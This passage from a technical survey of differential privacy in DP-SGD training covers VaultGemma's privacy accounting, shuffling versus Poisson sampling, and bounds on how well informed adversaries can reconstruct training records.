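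The more recent run is VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports σ = 0.614, T = 100,000, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, and ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Without sampling, a single step at that σ would already have an ε of about 11 at this δ, so nearly all of the protection comes from the sampling rate. The report gives neither that rate nor the total number of training sequences.

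The report does give the dataset's size as 13 trillion tokens. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, that would be 12.7 billion sequences and a q of about 0.00004, and each sequence would have entered about four batches. A rough calculation from the mixture above then gives an ε of about 1.7. The published 2.0 would fit a training set of about 10 billion sequences, which is plausible because the developers sampled documents by weight and repacked them. The stated ε is roughly the right size, but an outsider cannot reproduce it exactly.

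For this run, the normal approximation gives an ε below 0.3 with the same q, which is far too low. At so small a δ, the guarantee depends on the very rare step in which the record takes part and the noise points in the same direction as the record's contribution. A normal curve fitted to typical steps misses such events. Gomez and colleagues warn that approximations of this kind understate the privacy loss, and propose computing μ from a numerical accountant instead, so that the reported value is always a safe bound.

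### What has to be reported with σ

A reader needs q, T and δ as well as σ to check a stated ε. These settings also help in judging reconstruction risk, which can differ between runs with the same ε. For example, *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) computes how much an attacker can learn about a record directly from the sampling rates and noise multipliers, without using ε.

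The guarantee protects one record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and Sinha and colleagues sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. If one person supplies k records and all of them are used in the same step, that person can move the sum by kC, so the effective noise multiplier for that person is only σ/k. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting whole users would be better wherever the developer knows which data belong to whom.

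The guarantee also depends on the neighbouring relation, because replacing a record can move the sum twice as far as adding or removing one. For one full-batch step, noise with a standard deviation of C gives ε = 4.4 when neighbouring datasets differ by an added or removed record, and ε = 10 when they differ by a replaced one. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) note in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* that a developer needs roughly twice the noise to offer the same ε for replacement. Many recent papers use a third relation, called zero-out, which replaces a record with an empty one whose gradient is always zero. This keeps the size of the dataset fixed but moves the sum by at most C.

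Fixing the size also avoids a problem with step 5. If the developer divides by q times the true number of records, adding one record slightly changes the divisor and therefore the spread of the noise in every coordinate. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that this can reveal the record's presence. For a model with a million parameters, trained in full batches on 1,000 records, an informed adversary can subtract the known gradients and estimate the spread of the noise to within about 0.07 percent, while the two possible divisors differ by 0.1 percent. In audits on small datasets, four published implementations leaked more than their standard guarantee allowed.

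The effect shrinks as the dataset grows, and it is easy to avoid by dividing by a fixed public number. That division is post-processing and reveals nothing further about the data, so the usual σ-based guarantee holds.

### When the code shuffles and the accounting does not

All the sampling results above assume that each record enters each batch independently. Most training code instead shuffles the dataset, cuts it into batches of equal size and goes through them in order. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, report that most practical implementations still do this while stating an ε computed for Poisson sampling.

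Shuffling can give a much weaker guarantee than Poisson sampling. For the run with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 steps, Poisson sampling gives an ε below 1.96, while Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling has an ε above 10.99. Without shuffling, ε would be 10.997, so the random order adds almost no privacy. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

The proof uses an artificial dataset where the target has gradient +1 and every other record has −1. With batches of fixed size b, an ordinary batch sums to −b. The target's batch stands out because it sums to −b + 2, or to −b + 1 if an empty record has replaced the target. An attacker who spots that batch through the noise only has to decide whether its gap from −b is 1 or 2, as if there had been no shuffling. Under Poisson sampling, removing the target leaves no such gap.

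Real datasets are less convenient for the attacker. Annamalai and colleagues tested whether the gap still appears in actual training by training repeatedly with and without a target record and using an attacker's error rates to calculate a lower bound on ε. For a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1.0, the lower bound was 3.46 with batches of 100, a clear violation, and 0.96 with batches of 1,000, which shows no violation. Detecting a violation often required a powerful attacker, such as one who could insert chosen gradients. When the code carelessly formed the batches first and shuffled only their order, the true ε was at least 1.0, ten times the claimed 0.1.

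More noise can close the gap, but Ertan and van Dijk show that for one shuffled epoch of M steps, σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M) to keep a worst-case attacker from doing well. With 10,000 steps this minimum is 0.23, and below it the attacker can keep both error rates at or under about 27 percent. The minimum falls very slowly as M grows and is still 0.19 at a million steps. The same limit applies to Poisson sampling, up to a constant factor.

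The better remedy is to use Poisson sampling, as the accounting assumes. Poisson batches vary in size, which is awkward for hardware, so Chua and colleagues' *Scalable DP-SGD* pads small batches with empty records and trims large ones. On a dataset of 46 million advertising records, this method gave about the same accuracy as shuffling at the same σ. When the noise for shuffling was instead set by accounting that matched shuffling, the method was more accurate at small ε. At large ε, shuffling can need less noise than Poisson sampling. VaultGemma's developers began with uniform batches and then switched to this method. Their hardware had room for 524,288 sequences per step, almost nine standard deviations above the expected batch size, so they would practically never have to trim a batch.

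Trimming a batch weakens the guarantee, because removing one record then lets another take its place, and the sum can change by two gradients instead of one. The Poisson guarantee also holds only if nobody learns the batch sizes, but a server that collects updates from phones can count them. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, address both problems by adding a random number of empty records to each batch before any trimming. In their tests, revealing these masked counts weakened the guarantee by less than 1 percent once the average number of empty records matched the normal spread in batch size.

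Another option is to assign each record to one randomly chosen step per epoch, independently of the other records. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (2024) found that this scheme trains about as well as shuffling and gives about as much privacy as Poisson sampling, but the privacy figures came from simulation. Later work replaced the simulations with provable bounds. Feldman and Shenfeld report that for Gaussian noise, at the same σ and expected batch size, the scheme's guarantee is slightly better than Poisson sampling's in nearly all settings.

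## How far can the released output raise an attacker's chance of success?

An attacker who has narrowed a record down to two candidates will guess it correctly half the time without seeing any output, while one with a million candidates almost never will. A limit on reconstruction must therefore account for both the attacker's prior knowledge and the noise. Balle and colleagues proposed such a limit, called reconstruction robustness, in 2022. For Gaussian noise, later work reduced it to a formula with two inputs.

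### What counts as success

The definition starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the attacker believes about the target record before the release. The attacker's guess succeeds if its error, by some chosen measure, is no larger than a threshold η. A mechanism M is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust for that prior and error measure if, for every set D₋ of other records and every attack R,

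Pr[error(Z, R(M(D₋ ∪ {Z}))) ≤ η] ≤ γ.

The target Z is drawn at random from the prior, and the probability is taken over both Z and the mechanism's noise. The attack may use D₋, the prior and the training algorithm, so the attacker is the informed adversary with added beliefs about the missing record. Because γ is an average over the noise, an unlucky draw of the noise can expose a record more than γ suggests. Balle and colleagues note that a guarantee for every output is possible under differential privacy with δ = 0, but not under the relaxed versions that apply to Gaussian noise, because those versions put no upper limit on the privacy loss.

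The error measure and threshold determine what counts as a breach. If only the licence plate in a photograph of a car is sensitive, the error could be 0 when every digit of the reconstructed plate is right and 1 otherwise. Balle and colleagues call the choice a policy question, and say that the threshold should capture the smallest leak that would cause the person significant harm.

The baseline success κ is the attacker's highest chance of success when guessing from the prior alone. If a plate has four digits and all combinations are equally likely, κ is 1 in 10,000. If the attacker already knows two digits, κ is 1 in 100. When some values are more likely than others, κ is the probability of the most likely value.

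### Why the trade-off function caps success

The proof compares the real release with an imaginary one in which the target took no part.

1. Run the mechanism on the other records alone. The output then has nothing to do with Z, so whatever the attack guesses, it succeeds with probability at most κ.
2. Pick one possible record z, and let κ_z be the probability that the attack's guess in such a run happens to fall close enough to z. By step 1, the average of κ_z over the prior is at most κ.
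3. Use the attack as a membership test for z, declaring z present whenever the guess falls close enough to it. This test has a false-positive rate of κ_z, so its true-positive rate is at most 1 − f(κ_z). But the true-positive rate is just the attack's chance of success when z really is the target.
4. Average over the prior. The curve 1 − f is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises, so the average of 1 − f(κ_z) is at most 1 − f evaluated at the average κ_z. The curve never falls, so this is at most 1 − f(κ).

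Therefore, no attack can succeed with probability above 1 − f(κ). The nearer-candidate argument also linked membership to reconstruction, but it used a membership test between two equally likely candidates, whereas here the relevant false-positive rate is κ. When a secret is hard to guess, κ is tiny, and even a good membership test detects few records at such a low false-positive rate.

Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* that the argument only needs to compare leaving the target out with adding it. The sum of clipped gradients therefore has a sensitivity of C, even though swapping one candidate for another could change it by 2C. They also note that reconstruction robustness takes less noise than protection against membership inference, because it limits the attacker at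 a single false-positive rate, while the trade-off function limits membership inference at all of them.

### The cap for Gaussian noise

For a μ-GDP mechanism, substituting the trade-off function gives

success ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ).

Φ⁻¹ converts the attacker's baseline chance of success into a point on the standard normal distribution, and the release can raise that point by at most μ. A baseline of 1/10 corresponds to −1.28, which the release can raise to at most −0.28 when μ = 1. Since 39 percent of the distribution lies below −0.28, the attacker's chance of success is at most 39 percent.

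| μ | κ = 1/2 | κ = 1/10 | κ = 10⁻⁴ | κ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 22% | 0.064% | 0.0011% |
| 1 | 84% | 39% | 0.33% | 0.009% |
| 2 | 98% | 76% | 4.3% | 0.29% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 96% | 24% | 4.0% |
| 5 | about 100% | 99.99% | 90% | 60% |

Dong and colleagues regard μ = 3 as basically non-private, and the column for two candidates supports this. Yet at the same μ, an attacker trying to learn a random six-digit code (κ = 10⁻⁶) succeeds at most 4 percent of the time, although that cap is 40,000 times the baseline.

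The cap reaches 50 percent when κ = Φ(−μ). This value of κ is about 1 in 6 at μ = 1, 1 in 740 at μ = 3 and 1 in 3.5 million at μ = 5. In the full-batch run with σ = 1 and 100 steps, μ was 10, so the cap is 50 percent even for a secret that the attacker could otherwise guess only about once in 10²³ tries. A noise multiplier that seems large enough for one step can leave very little provable protection after 100 steps.

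With two equally likely candidates, an attacker can reach the cap exactly. Suppose the candidates' gradients have length C and point in opposite directions. Along the line through them, the attacker sees a number centred on either C or −C, with a standard deviation of σC, and guesses the candidate from its sign. For a single step, the guess is right with probability Φ(1/σ), which equals Φ(μ). This example confirms the conjecture by Kulynych and colleagues that their general version of the bound holds with equality in some non-trivial setting.

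Real candidates are usually harder to tell apart than in the worst case. With C = 5 and σ = 1, the clipped gradients of patients A and B are about (1.8, 4.5, 0.9, 0.9) and (0.5, 4.9, 0.5, 0.5). These are only 1.5 apart, while the noise has a standard deviation of 5 in each entry. An attacker who knows every other record and thinks A and B equally likely can therefore guess correctly at most 56 percent of the time, far below the cap of 84 percent.

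Margaryan and Gupta (2026) prove a version of the bound that accounts for this in *Ball Differential Privacy*. It replaces the sensitivity with the largest distance between the noiseless outputs for a reference record and any candidate. With A as the reference, the cap for this pair falls to 62 percent. The improvement holds only for that list of candidates, so a developer who does not know the attacker's list must use the general cap.

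### Older and looser bounds

A developer who knows only that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private can still limit reconstruction, because the definition implies a success rate of at most κe^ε + δ. Balle and colleagues proved this for δ = 0, and also derived a tighter bound from ρ-zCDP:

success ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²), for ρ below ln(1/κ).

For one release at σ = 1, the three bounds compare as follows.

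| κ | κe^ε + δ, at ε = 4.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ | From ρ = 0.5 | From the trade-off function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 1/10 | 100% | 52% | 39% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.80% | 0.44% | 0.33% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0090% | 0.0116% | 0.0087% |

The (ε, δ) bound is useless for ten candidates but almost exact for a million. Plotted against κ, it is a straight line that touches the curve 1 − f(κ) at one point and lies above it everywhere else. For ε = 4.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they touch near κ = 5 × 10⁻⁷. The same release also satisfies the definition with ε = 3.2 and δ = 0.0008. Few developers would publish this pair because δ is so large, but at κ = 10⁻⁴ it gives the exact cap of 0.33 percent.

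The gap between the bounds widens as the noise shrinks. At μ = 5, ε is about 33 for δ = 10⁻⁵, and κe^ε exceeds 100 percent for any κ above about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. For κ = 10⁻⁶, the zCDP bound is 97 percent and the trade-off function gives 60 percent.

*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* instead limits how many bits the output can carry about the record. Hayes and colleagues compared this information-based bound with theirs for a single step at σ = 1. With ten candidates, the information-based bound allows a success rate of up to 63 percent, while theirs allows up to 39 percent. With a hundred candidates, the limits are 35 percent and about 9 percent. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) describes the trade-off bound as empirically the tightest known in many settings, and derives an equivalent bound by another route.

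### An attack that comes close to the cap

In 2023, Hayes and colleagues tested how near an actual attack could get. Their informed adversary has a shortlist of candidates and sees the noisy gradient from every step. The attack works like this:

1. At each step, subtract the clipped gradients of the known records from the noisy sum. This leaves the target's clipped gradient plus the noise.
2. Compute the clipped gradient that each candidate would have had at that step.
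3. Score each candidate by the inner product of its gradient with the remainder from step 1, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.
4. Add up each candidate's scores over all steps and choose the candidate with the highest total.

If every clipped gradient has length C, the true candidate's score at each step has mean C² and standard deviation σC². The score of a candidate whose gradient is at right angles to the target's has mean 0 and the same standard deviation. After T steps, the gap between the two totals is √T/σ standard deviations, which equals μ. For ten candidates with gradients at right angles to one another and μ = 1, the attack picks the right one about 34 percent of the time, and the cap is 39 percent.

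Margaryan and Gupta derived the best possible attack on a single Gaussian release. When the candidates are equally likely, the attack computes the output each would have produced without noise and picks the candidate whose output is nearest to the actual release. If all the gradients have the same length, this candidate also has the largest inner product, so the simpler inner-product score already gives the best possible attack. When some candidates are likelier than others, the best attack also gives them more weight.

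The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Hayes and colleagues took an image classifier already trained on other pictures and retrained its last layer on 500 images, in 100 full-batch steps with C = 1. They gave the attacker ten candidates for the missing image and ran the attack 10,000 times at each privacy level.

| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Cap from the Gaussian formula | Accuracy of the classifier |
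|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 62% |
| 10 | 76% | 89% |
| 100 | about 100% | 91% |

At all three levels, the attack's success was very close to the bound, so the bound is a fair estimate of a shortlist attacker's success and not just an upper limit. At ε = 10, where the older zCDP bound ruled out nothing, the noise still makes this attacker fail about a quarter of the time. An attack that started from random pixels and searched for an image to match the gradients did substantially worse, even though the experimenters matched its result to the nearest of the ten candidates.

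In Hayes and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, increasing the model's size from 7,960 to 796,000 parameters barely changed the attack's success. This is expected if only the directions of the candidates' gradients matter. Replacing the candidate digits with random noise images also made little difference.

The attack fell short of the cap when the clipping norm C was larger, because many gradients were then shorter than C and the noise hid them better than the bound assumes. The gap also widened for long candidate lists at large ε, although it stayed fairly small with ε below 10 and up to about a thousand candidates.

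Knowledge of the other records mattered far more. An attacker who could not subtract the other records' gradients did somewhat worse when there were four of them and no better than chance when there were 128. An outsider who knows little about the training set therefore succeeds much less often than the cap allows, at least with this attack.

### The same ε can hide different risks

When only some steps use a record, the attacker does not know which scores contain its gradient. Hayes and colleagues adapted the attack to keep only each candidate's highest qT scores, where qT is the expected number of steps that include the target. At q = 0.02 this version came fairly close to the bound, while the original fell well short.

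They then varied the sampling rate q, adjusting the noise to keep the guarantee at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ over 100 steps. With ten candidates, the bound on the attack's success was about 20 percent at q = 0.01 and 35 percent at q = 0.99. The attack succeeded about 15 and 32 percent of the time, so the difference between the two sampling rates is not a product of loose analysis. At ε = 32 with a hundred candidates, the bound ranged from 40 percent at q = 0.01 to 100 percent at q = 0.99.

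This happens because ε at a small δ depends on rare, very revealing outputs, while an attacker's success at picking the record from ten candidates depends mostly on ordinary outputs. At q = 0.01, the record takes part in none of the 100 steps in 37 percent of runs, and the attacker then learns nothing about it. In the other runs, it usually takes part only once or twice, but with less noise to hide it. At q = 0.99, the record slightly affects nearly every step, and the attacker can combine these small effects.

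Kaissis and colleagues explain the result through the trade-off function. Two runs with the same (ε, δ) pair have success curves that touch the same straight line, κe^ε + δ, but generally at different values of κ. A low sampling rate therefore does not protect better against every attacker. The run with q = 0.01 is better protected when the attacker has ten candidates, but it is less protected than the other run at the much smaller κ where its own curve touches the line.

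With sampling, the trade-off function no longer has a simple formula. Hayes and colleagues estimated the cap by simulating a million outputs without the target and keeping the fraction κ that most strongly suggested its presence. This works for ten candidates, but at κ = 10⁻⁷ a million outputs are too few, because the method would keep only a tenth of one on average. Kaissis and colleagues replaced the simulation with a fast series approximation, which matched exact calculations closely but may underestimate the cap. Kulynych and colleagues computed the trade-off function with numerical accountants, which gives a provable cap.

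### One bound for several attacks

The proof requires only a rule for deciding whether an attack on record z succeeded, so Kulynych and colleagues apply the same cap, 1 − f(κ), to two attacks besides reconstruction of a whole record. In attribute inference, κ is the frequency of the missing field's most common value. In singling out, a step towards re-identification, the attacker succeeds by giving a description that fits the target and none of the known records. Here κ is the highest probability, under the prior, that any single permitted description fits the target.

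The risk can be measured as the increase in an attacker's chance of success over the baseline κ, in percentage points. For a Gaussian release, the largest increase at any baseline is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. At μ = 1 this is 38 points, reached when κ is about 31 percent. A developer can compute this maximum with ordinary privacy accounting software, because it equals the smallest δ for which the mechanism satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy.

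The bound on an attacker's success depends heavily on the method of analysis, even when the data and the noise are the same. The state-level data from the 2020 US Census have a guarantee of ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A standard calculation from ε allows an attacker's success in attribute inference to rise by more than 99 percentage points. The Rényi-based bound from Balle and colleagues allows a rise of 73 points, and the trade-off function allows 52. Even the 52-point bound is a weak guarantee for someone whose secret the attacker could already guess about a quarter of the time.

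Kulynych and colleagues add that for an attacker trying to infer a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the increase is below 0.001 percentage points. This figure seems too low. A Gaussian release with the same 52-point maximum has μ of about 1.4, which at κ = 10⁻⁴ caps the attacker's chance of success at about 1 percent. That cap is about 100 times the prevalence, an increase of about one percentage point.

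If we instead set κ to 99.99 percent, the accuracy of always guessing "healthy", no attack can improve on it by more than 0.01 percentage points, with or without noise. That limit does not protect people who have the disease, because an attacker who identified every one of them would gain only 0.01 points.

### Where κ comes from

The disease example shows how much the cap depends on κ, which describes the attacker and not the mechanism. For the four-digit licence plate at μ = 2, the cap is 4.3 percent, but it rises to 37 percent for the same release if the attacker has seen two of the digits elsewhere. The developer may have no way of knowing what an attacker has already seen.

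An unrealistic prior can make almost any release look safe. In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues assumed an attacker who had no idea what a digit looks like and treated every combination of pixel values as equally likely. Success meant guessing every pixel of a 28 by 28 image to within about an eighth of the brightness range, which gives a κ of about 10⁻⁴⁷². By the Gaussian formula, the cap on the attacker's chance of success would stay below 50 percent up to a μ of about 46. Any real attacker knows that digits consist of a few pen strokes, so they start with a far higher κ. The strict threshold is also misleading, because reconstructions were still easy to recognise when only 60 percent of their pixels were that close.

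A developer with samples from the prior can estimate κ by finding the largest share of them that a single guess is close enough to. Under the error bound that Hayes and colleagues give, the developer needs about 24/κ samples to be 95 percent confident that the true κ is at most twice the estimate, which is 24 million samples for κ = 10⁻⁶. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, note that κ may be hard to compute for data such as natural language. A sentence has many near-equivalents, and an attacker who knows the writer or the subject can predict much of it.

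Kulynych and colleagues suggest modelling specific attackers. For the HIV status column of a medical dataset, an attacker with no particular target might start from the prevalence in the general population. A journalist who has looked up one patient might start from the prevalence among people of the same age and background. They warn that a developer could make a release look safer than it is by choosing too low a baseline. For high-risk cases such as public model releases, they recommend reporting the largest increase across all values of κ.

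Balle and colleagues suggest that κ can be chosen less cautiously, because their bound already assumes an attacker who knows every other record. This is plausible, given how badly the shortlist attack did without that knowledge, but they don't say how much less cautious the choice can be.

Protecting against reconstruction without any assumptions about the attacker's prior requires ordinary differential privacy. Balle and colleagues prove that if a mechanism resists exact reconstruction for every pair of candidates, with suitable odds between the two, it must satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy. A developer can therefore rely on the lighter noise that suffices against reconstruction only by assuming that there are specific things attackers don't already know.

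Margaryan and Gupta point out that a high measured attack success rate may reflect a short candidate list more than any leak from the model. Identifying the right record 60 percent of the time is alarming with a million candidates but modest with two, because random guessing would already succeed half the time.

Even with a well-chosen κ, the cap counts each guess as either a success or a failure. That suits a password or a plate number, where a near miss is often worthless. But a blurred face just outside the threshold counts as a failure even if a friend would recognise it, so Bourne and Allison bound the attacker's average error instead.

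## How much noise prevents recovery of a whole record?

At the same noise level, working out a whole record from the noisy output is far harder for an attacker than recognising the right record on a shortlist.

### Checking a guess and finding a record

An informed adversary can subtract the known records' gradients from one step's noisy sum. This leaves the target's clipped gradient, whose length is at most C, plus noise of length about σC√p, where p is the number of model parameters. For VaultGemma, with σ = 0.614 and a billion parameters, the noise is about 19,000 times as long as the gradient's maximum length.

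The attacker can still check a guess with the inner-product score, which measures the remainder along only one direction. If the gradients are orthogonal and have length C, the score's signal-to-noise ratio is 1/σ (1.6 for VaultGemma), regardless of how many parameters the model has.

Recovering a whole record is difficult because there are so many candidates. Among M wrong candidates, the highest score will typically be about √(2 ln M) standard deviations above zero. The right candidate scores higher than all of them only if 1/σ is larger than that, which means ln M < 1/(2σ²). One release can therefore pick the right record out of roughly e^(1/(2σ²)) candidates. This is fewer than two at σ = 1 and about 5 × 10²¹ at σ = 0.1, which is still far fewer than the 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels.

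### How much one release can reveal

Identifying one of M equally likely candidates takes ln M nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the estimate above suggests that one release reveals at most about 1/(2σ²) nats. This limit holds for every attack and every prior. The proof uses mutual information, the average amount by which the output reduces uncertainty about the record.

1. For a given target, the remainder is Gaussian noise centred on the target's clipped gradient g.
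2. The mutual information is the average divergence between this distribution and the mixture of remainders over all possible targets. Divergence here means the average privacy loss.
3. Replacing the mixture by any other fixed distribution can only raise that average. Choose pure noise, which is what would remain if the target had taken no part.
4. The divergence from pure noise is then the mean privacy loss of one release, which is at most 1/(2σ²) because clipping keeps g no longer than C.

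At σ = 1 the limit is 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits.

Bourne and Allison prove the corresponding limit for a whole DP-SGD run by adding up each step's contribution. With sampling, that contribution is the divergence of the mixture that sampling produces from pure noise. One of their MNIST runs, with 4,900 steps, q = 0.0204, σ = 1.11 and ε = 8, reveals at most 1.8 bits about a record. The record takes part in about 100 steps, and the limit would be 59 bits if the attacker knew which ones, so most of the protection in this run comes from hiding when the record took part.

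### From limited information to unavoidable error

Rate-distortion theory, which is used to calculate how much quality a compressed picture or sound must lose, converts a limit on information into a minimum error. For a single number drawn from a normal distribution with variance v, any description that carries R nats of information about it leaves a mean squared error of at least v·e^(−2R), so one extra bit can at best halve the typical error.

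If a record has d independent numbers, the R nats are divided among them, so the attacker's root-mean-square error is at least e^(−R/d) times the error of guessing without the output. This factor is 0.99 when R = d/100, 0.90 when R = d/10, 0.37 when R = d and 0.05 when R = 3d. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has d = 12,288 numbers. If they were independent and normal, one release at σ = 1 could reduce the attacker's error by at most 0.004 percent.

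Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove a more general version for any ρ-zCDP mechanism and any attack by an informed adversary. If x is the target and x̂ the reconstruction, then

E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖² ≥ (1/(2πe)) · e^(2(h − ρ)/d).

Here h is the differential entropy of the record after rescaling its coordinates to a mean square of 1. It measures how widely the possible records are spread, and it falls when the coordinates depend on one another. The right-hand side is e^(−2ρ/d) for independent normal coordinates, as above, and 0.70 times that for independent uniform coordinates.

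The proof starts from the fact that a reconstruction is post-processing, so it carries at most ρ nats of information about the record. The uncertainty it leaves about the record is at most the entropy of normal noise with the same mean squared error. The reconstruction therefore carries at least h minus that entropy. This lower bound rises as the error shrinks, and it cannot exceed ρ, so the error cannot fall below the stated minimum.

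### The transition near ρ = d

If h grows in proportion to d, the bound rules out accurate reconstruction whenever ρ is far below d. Balle and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2022 for two priors, a uniform distribution over a ball and a sufficiently wide normal distribution. With either prior, if ρ grows more slowly than d, the chance of a close reconstruction shrinks exponentially in d. Their result does not establish whether reconstruction becomes possible when ρ exceeds d.

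Cairney-Leeming and colleagues show that it does, using an attack on private linear regression. The developer trains the model to its exact optimum and then adds Gaussian noise to the weights. At the optimum, the gradients of all the records and of the regularisation term (a penalty on large weights) sum to zero. An attacker who adds up all of these except the target's gradient therefore gets the target's gradient with its sign reversed. In a linear model this gradient is the record multiplied by a single number, as it was for patient A. The attacker sees only the noisy weights, so the calculation gives the record's direction plus noise. The attacker then rescales the result to the typical length of a record.

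With suitable regularisation and clipping, and at least about as many training records as dimensions, the attack's squared error relative to the record's squared length is at most a constant times d/ρ. This error ignores the record's overall sign and some uncertainty about its scale, so the attacker may have to choose between a picture and its negative. Together, the bound and the attack put the transition near ρ = d.

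For a 64 by 64 colour image, ρ = d corresponds to σ = 1/√(2 × 12,288), or about 0.0064, for one release. Neighbouring datasets here differ by the replacement of one record, so σ is relative to the largest change a replacement can cause. For a sum of clipped gradients that change is 2C, so the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.013C. Geometry gives a similar result, because at this σ the noise across 12,288 coordinates has a length of about 0.7 times the sensitivity, which is close to the length of the signal.

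This threshold allows far more leakage than developers usually accept. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues equate the common setting of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ with a ρ of about 1.

They also tested the attack on photographs of elephants and pandas, shrunk to between 12 and 12,288 numbers each. Plotted against ρ/d, the error curves for the different sizes coincided, with the change from failure to success near 1. These results show only that this attack fails on photographs below ρ = d. The proof that every attack fails requires entropy proportional to d, which may not hold for photographs because neighbouring pixels are so alike. A σ of 0.0064 is better read as roughly the level at which a simple attack begins to work than as a safe minimum.

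### Effective dimension

Suppose all the records lie in an s-dimensional subspace that the attacker knows. The attacker can then discard the noise outside that subspace, and Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that the transition moves to ρ = s. For example, if patient records have 1,000 columns that are all weighted sums of the same ten underlying measurements, s would be 10.

| Effective dimension s | σ at which ρ = s, one release | σ at which ρ = s, 100 full-batch steps |
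|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.22 |
| 12,288 | 0.0064 | 0.064 |

For the same reason, a model with more parameters does not hide records better. If the gradient has a billion entries, noise is added to all of them, but small changes to an image of 12,288 numbers can move the gradient in at most 12,288 independent directions.

Photographs do not lie exactly in any small subspace. In a test on small photographs of frogs and trucks, the attackers estimated the s directions in which the known images varied most and kept only the part of the reconstruction along them. The transition again depended on ρ/s. But with s = 10, the error leveled off as ρ grew, because ten directions cannot represent all the detail in a photograph. This suggests that attackers can recover a coarse version of a picture at a much smaller ρ than they need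 to recover the fine detail.

### Guaranteed error for real images

To get a guarantee for actual photographs, Bourne and Allison use a sample to estimate a lower limit on the photographs' entropy. They report the attacker's root-mean-square error divided by that of the best guess made without the output, which for pixels is the average image. A ratio of 1 means the attacker gained nothing useful from training. The bounds hold with 95 percent confidence over the choice of sample, against an informed adversary who sees every noisy update and knows the distribution of the data.

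These are the results at ε = 8, where CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces and ImageNette a small subset of ImageNet:

| Dataset | σ | Most information revealed | Minimum pixel error | Minimum perceptual error | Accuracy (without privacy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.11 | 1.8 bits | 0.75 | 0.73 | 97.0% (98.9%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.15 | 1.8 bits | 0.71 | 0.82 | 65.5% (90.5%) |
| CelebA | 1.15 | 1.8 bits | 0.70 | 0.80 | 95.7% (97.1%) |
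| ImageNette | 1.95 | 2.1 bits | 0.68 | not computed | 60.3% (77.9%) |

At ε = 16, the minimum pixel error on CelebA is still 0.513, and the classifier's accuracy is within one percentage point of its accuracy when trained without privacy. At ε = 32, the minimum falls to 0.13 on three of the datasets and to zero on ImageNette, and at ε = 64 it is zero on all four.

A ratio of 0.70 still allows an attacker to remove half of the squared error. Pixel error is also a poor measure of whether someone would recognise a face, because shifting a picture slightly changes many pixels but hardly affects what a viewer sees. The perceptual version therefore uses LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the features that a trained image-recognition network extracts from them. The limit on information stays the same, and only the entropy and the prior-only error have to be recalculated for these features. On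 CelebA at ε = 16, the minimum perceptual error is 0.588.

These minimum errors are well below the errors of an actual attack. Bourne and Allison attacked a deliberately simple model whose gradient for each image is the image itself. On CelebA, after one full-batch release at σ = 1, the attack's average pixel error was 0.92 and the bound was 0.79. At σ = 0.1, the attack's error was 0.71 and the bound was zero. Part of this gap arises because the attack could only output weighted averages of its 44,000 example faces. An attacker with a better model of faces might get closer to the bound.

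Much of the looseness comes from how the bound handles high-dimensional images. Estimating the entropy of a whole photograph would take far too many samples, so Bourne and Allison rotate the image's coordinates and split them into small blocks. The calculation then assumes that the attacker can use all the revealed information on every block at once. For CelebA at ε = 8, there are 768 blocks of 16 numbers, so the calculation allows for about 1,400 bits in total, although training reveals at most 1.8 bits.

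This effect was measured with a release designed to help reconstruction, which gives the number of the most similar picture in a fixed catalogue. Counting only the information that each block actually received raised the lower bound on error by 0.10 to 0.33. An attack on this release came within about 0.03 of the corrected bound. DP-SGD is harder to exploit than the catalogue at the same number of bits, because the information it reveals is spread over a noisy gradient and less useful for reconstructing a picture.

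For 64 by 64 colour photographs, Bourne and Allison's guarantee on CelebA stops applying somewhere between 13 and 33 bits, while the linear-regression attack needs a ρ of about 12,288 nats, or 17,700 bits, to recover a full picture. Neither result establishes where in that range an attacker who knows what photographs look like would begin to succeed.

### Earlier bounds based on Fisher information

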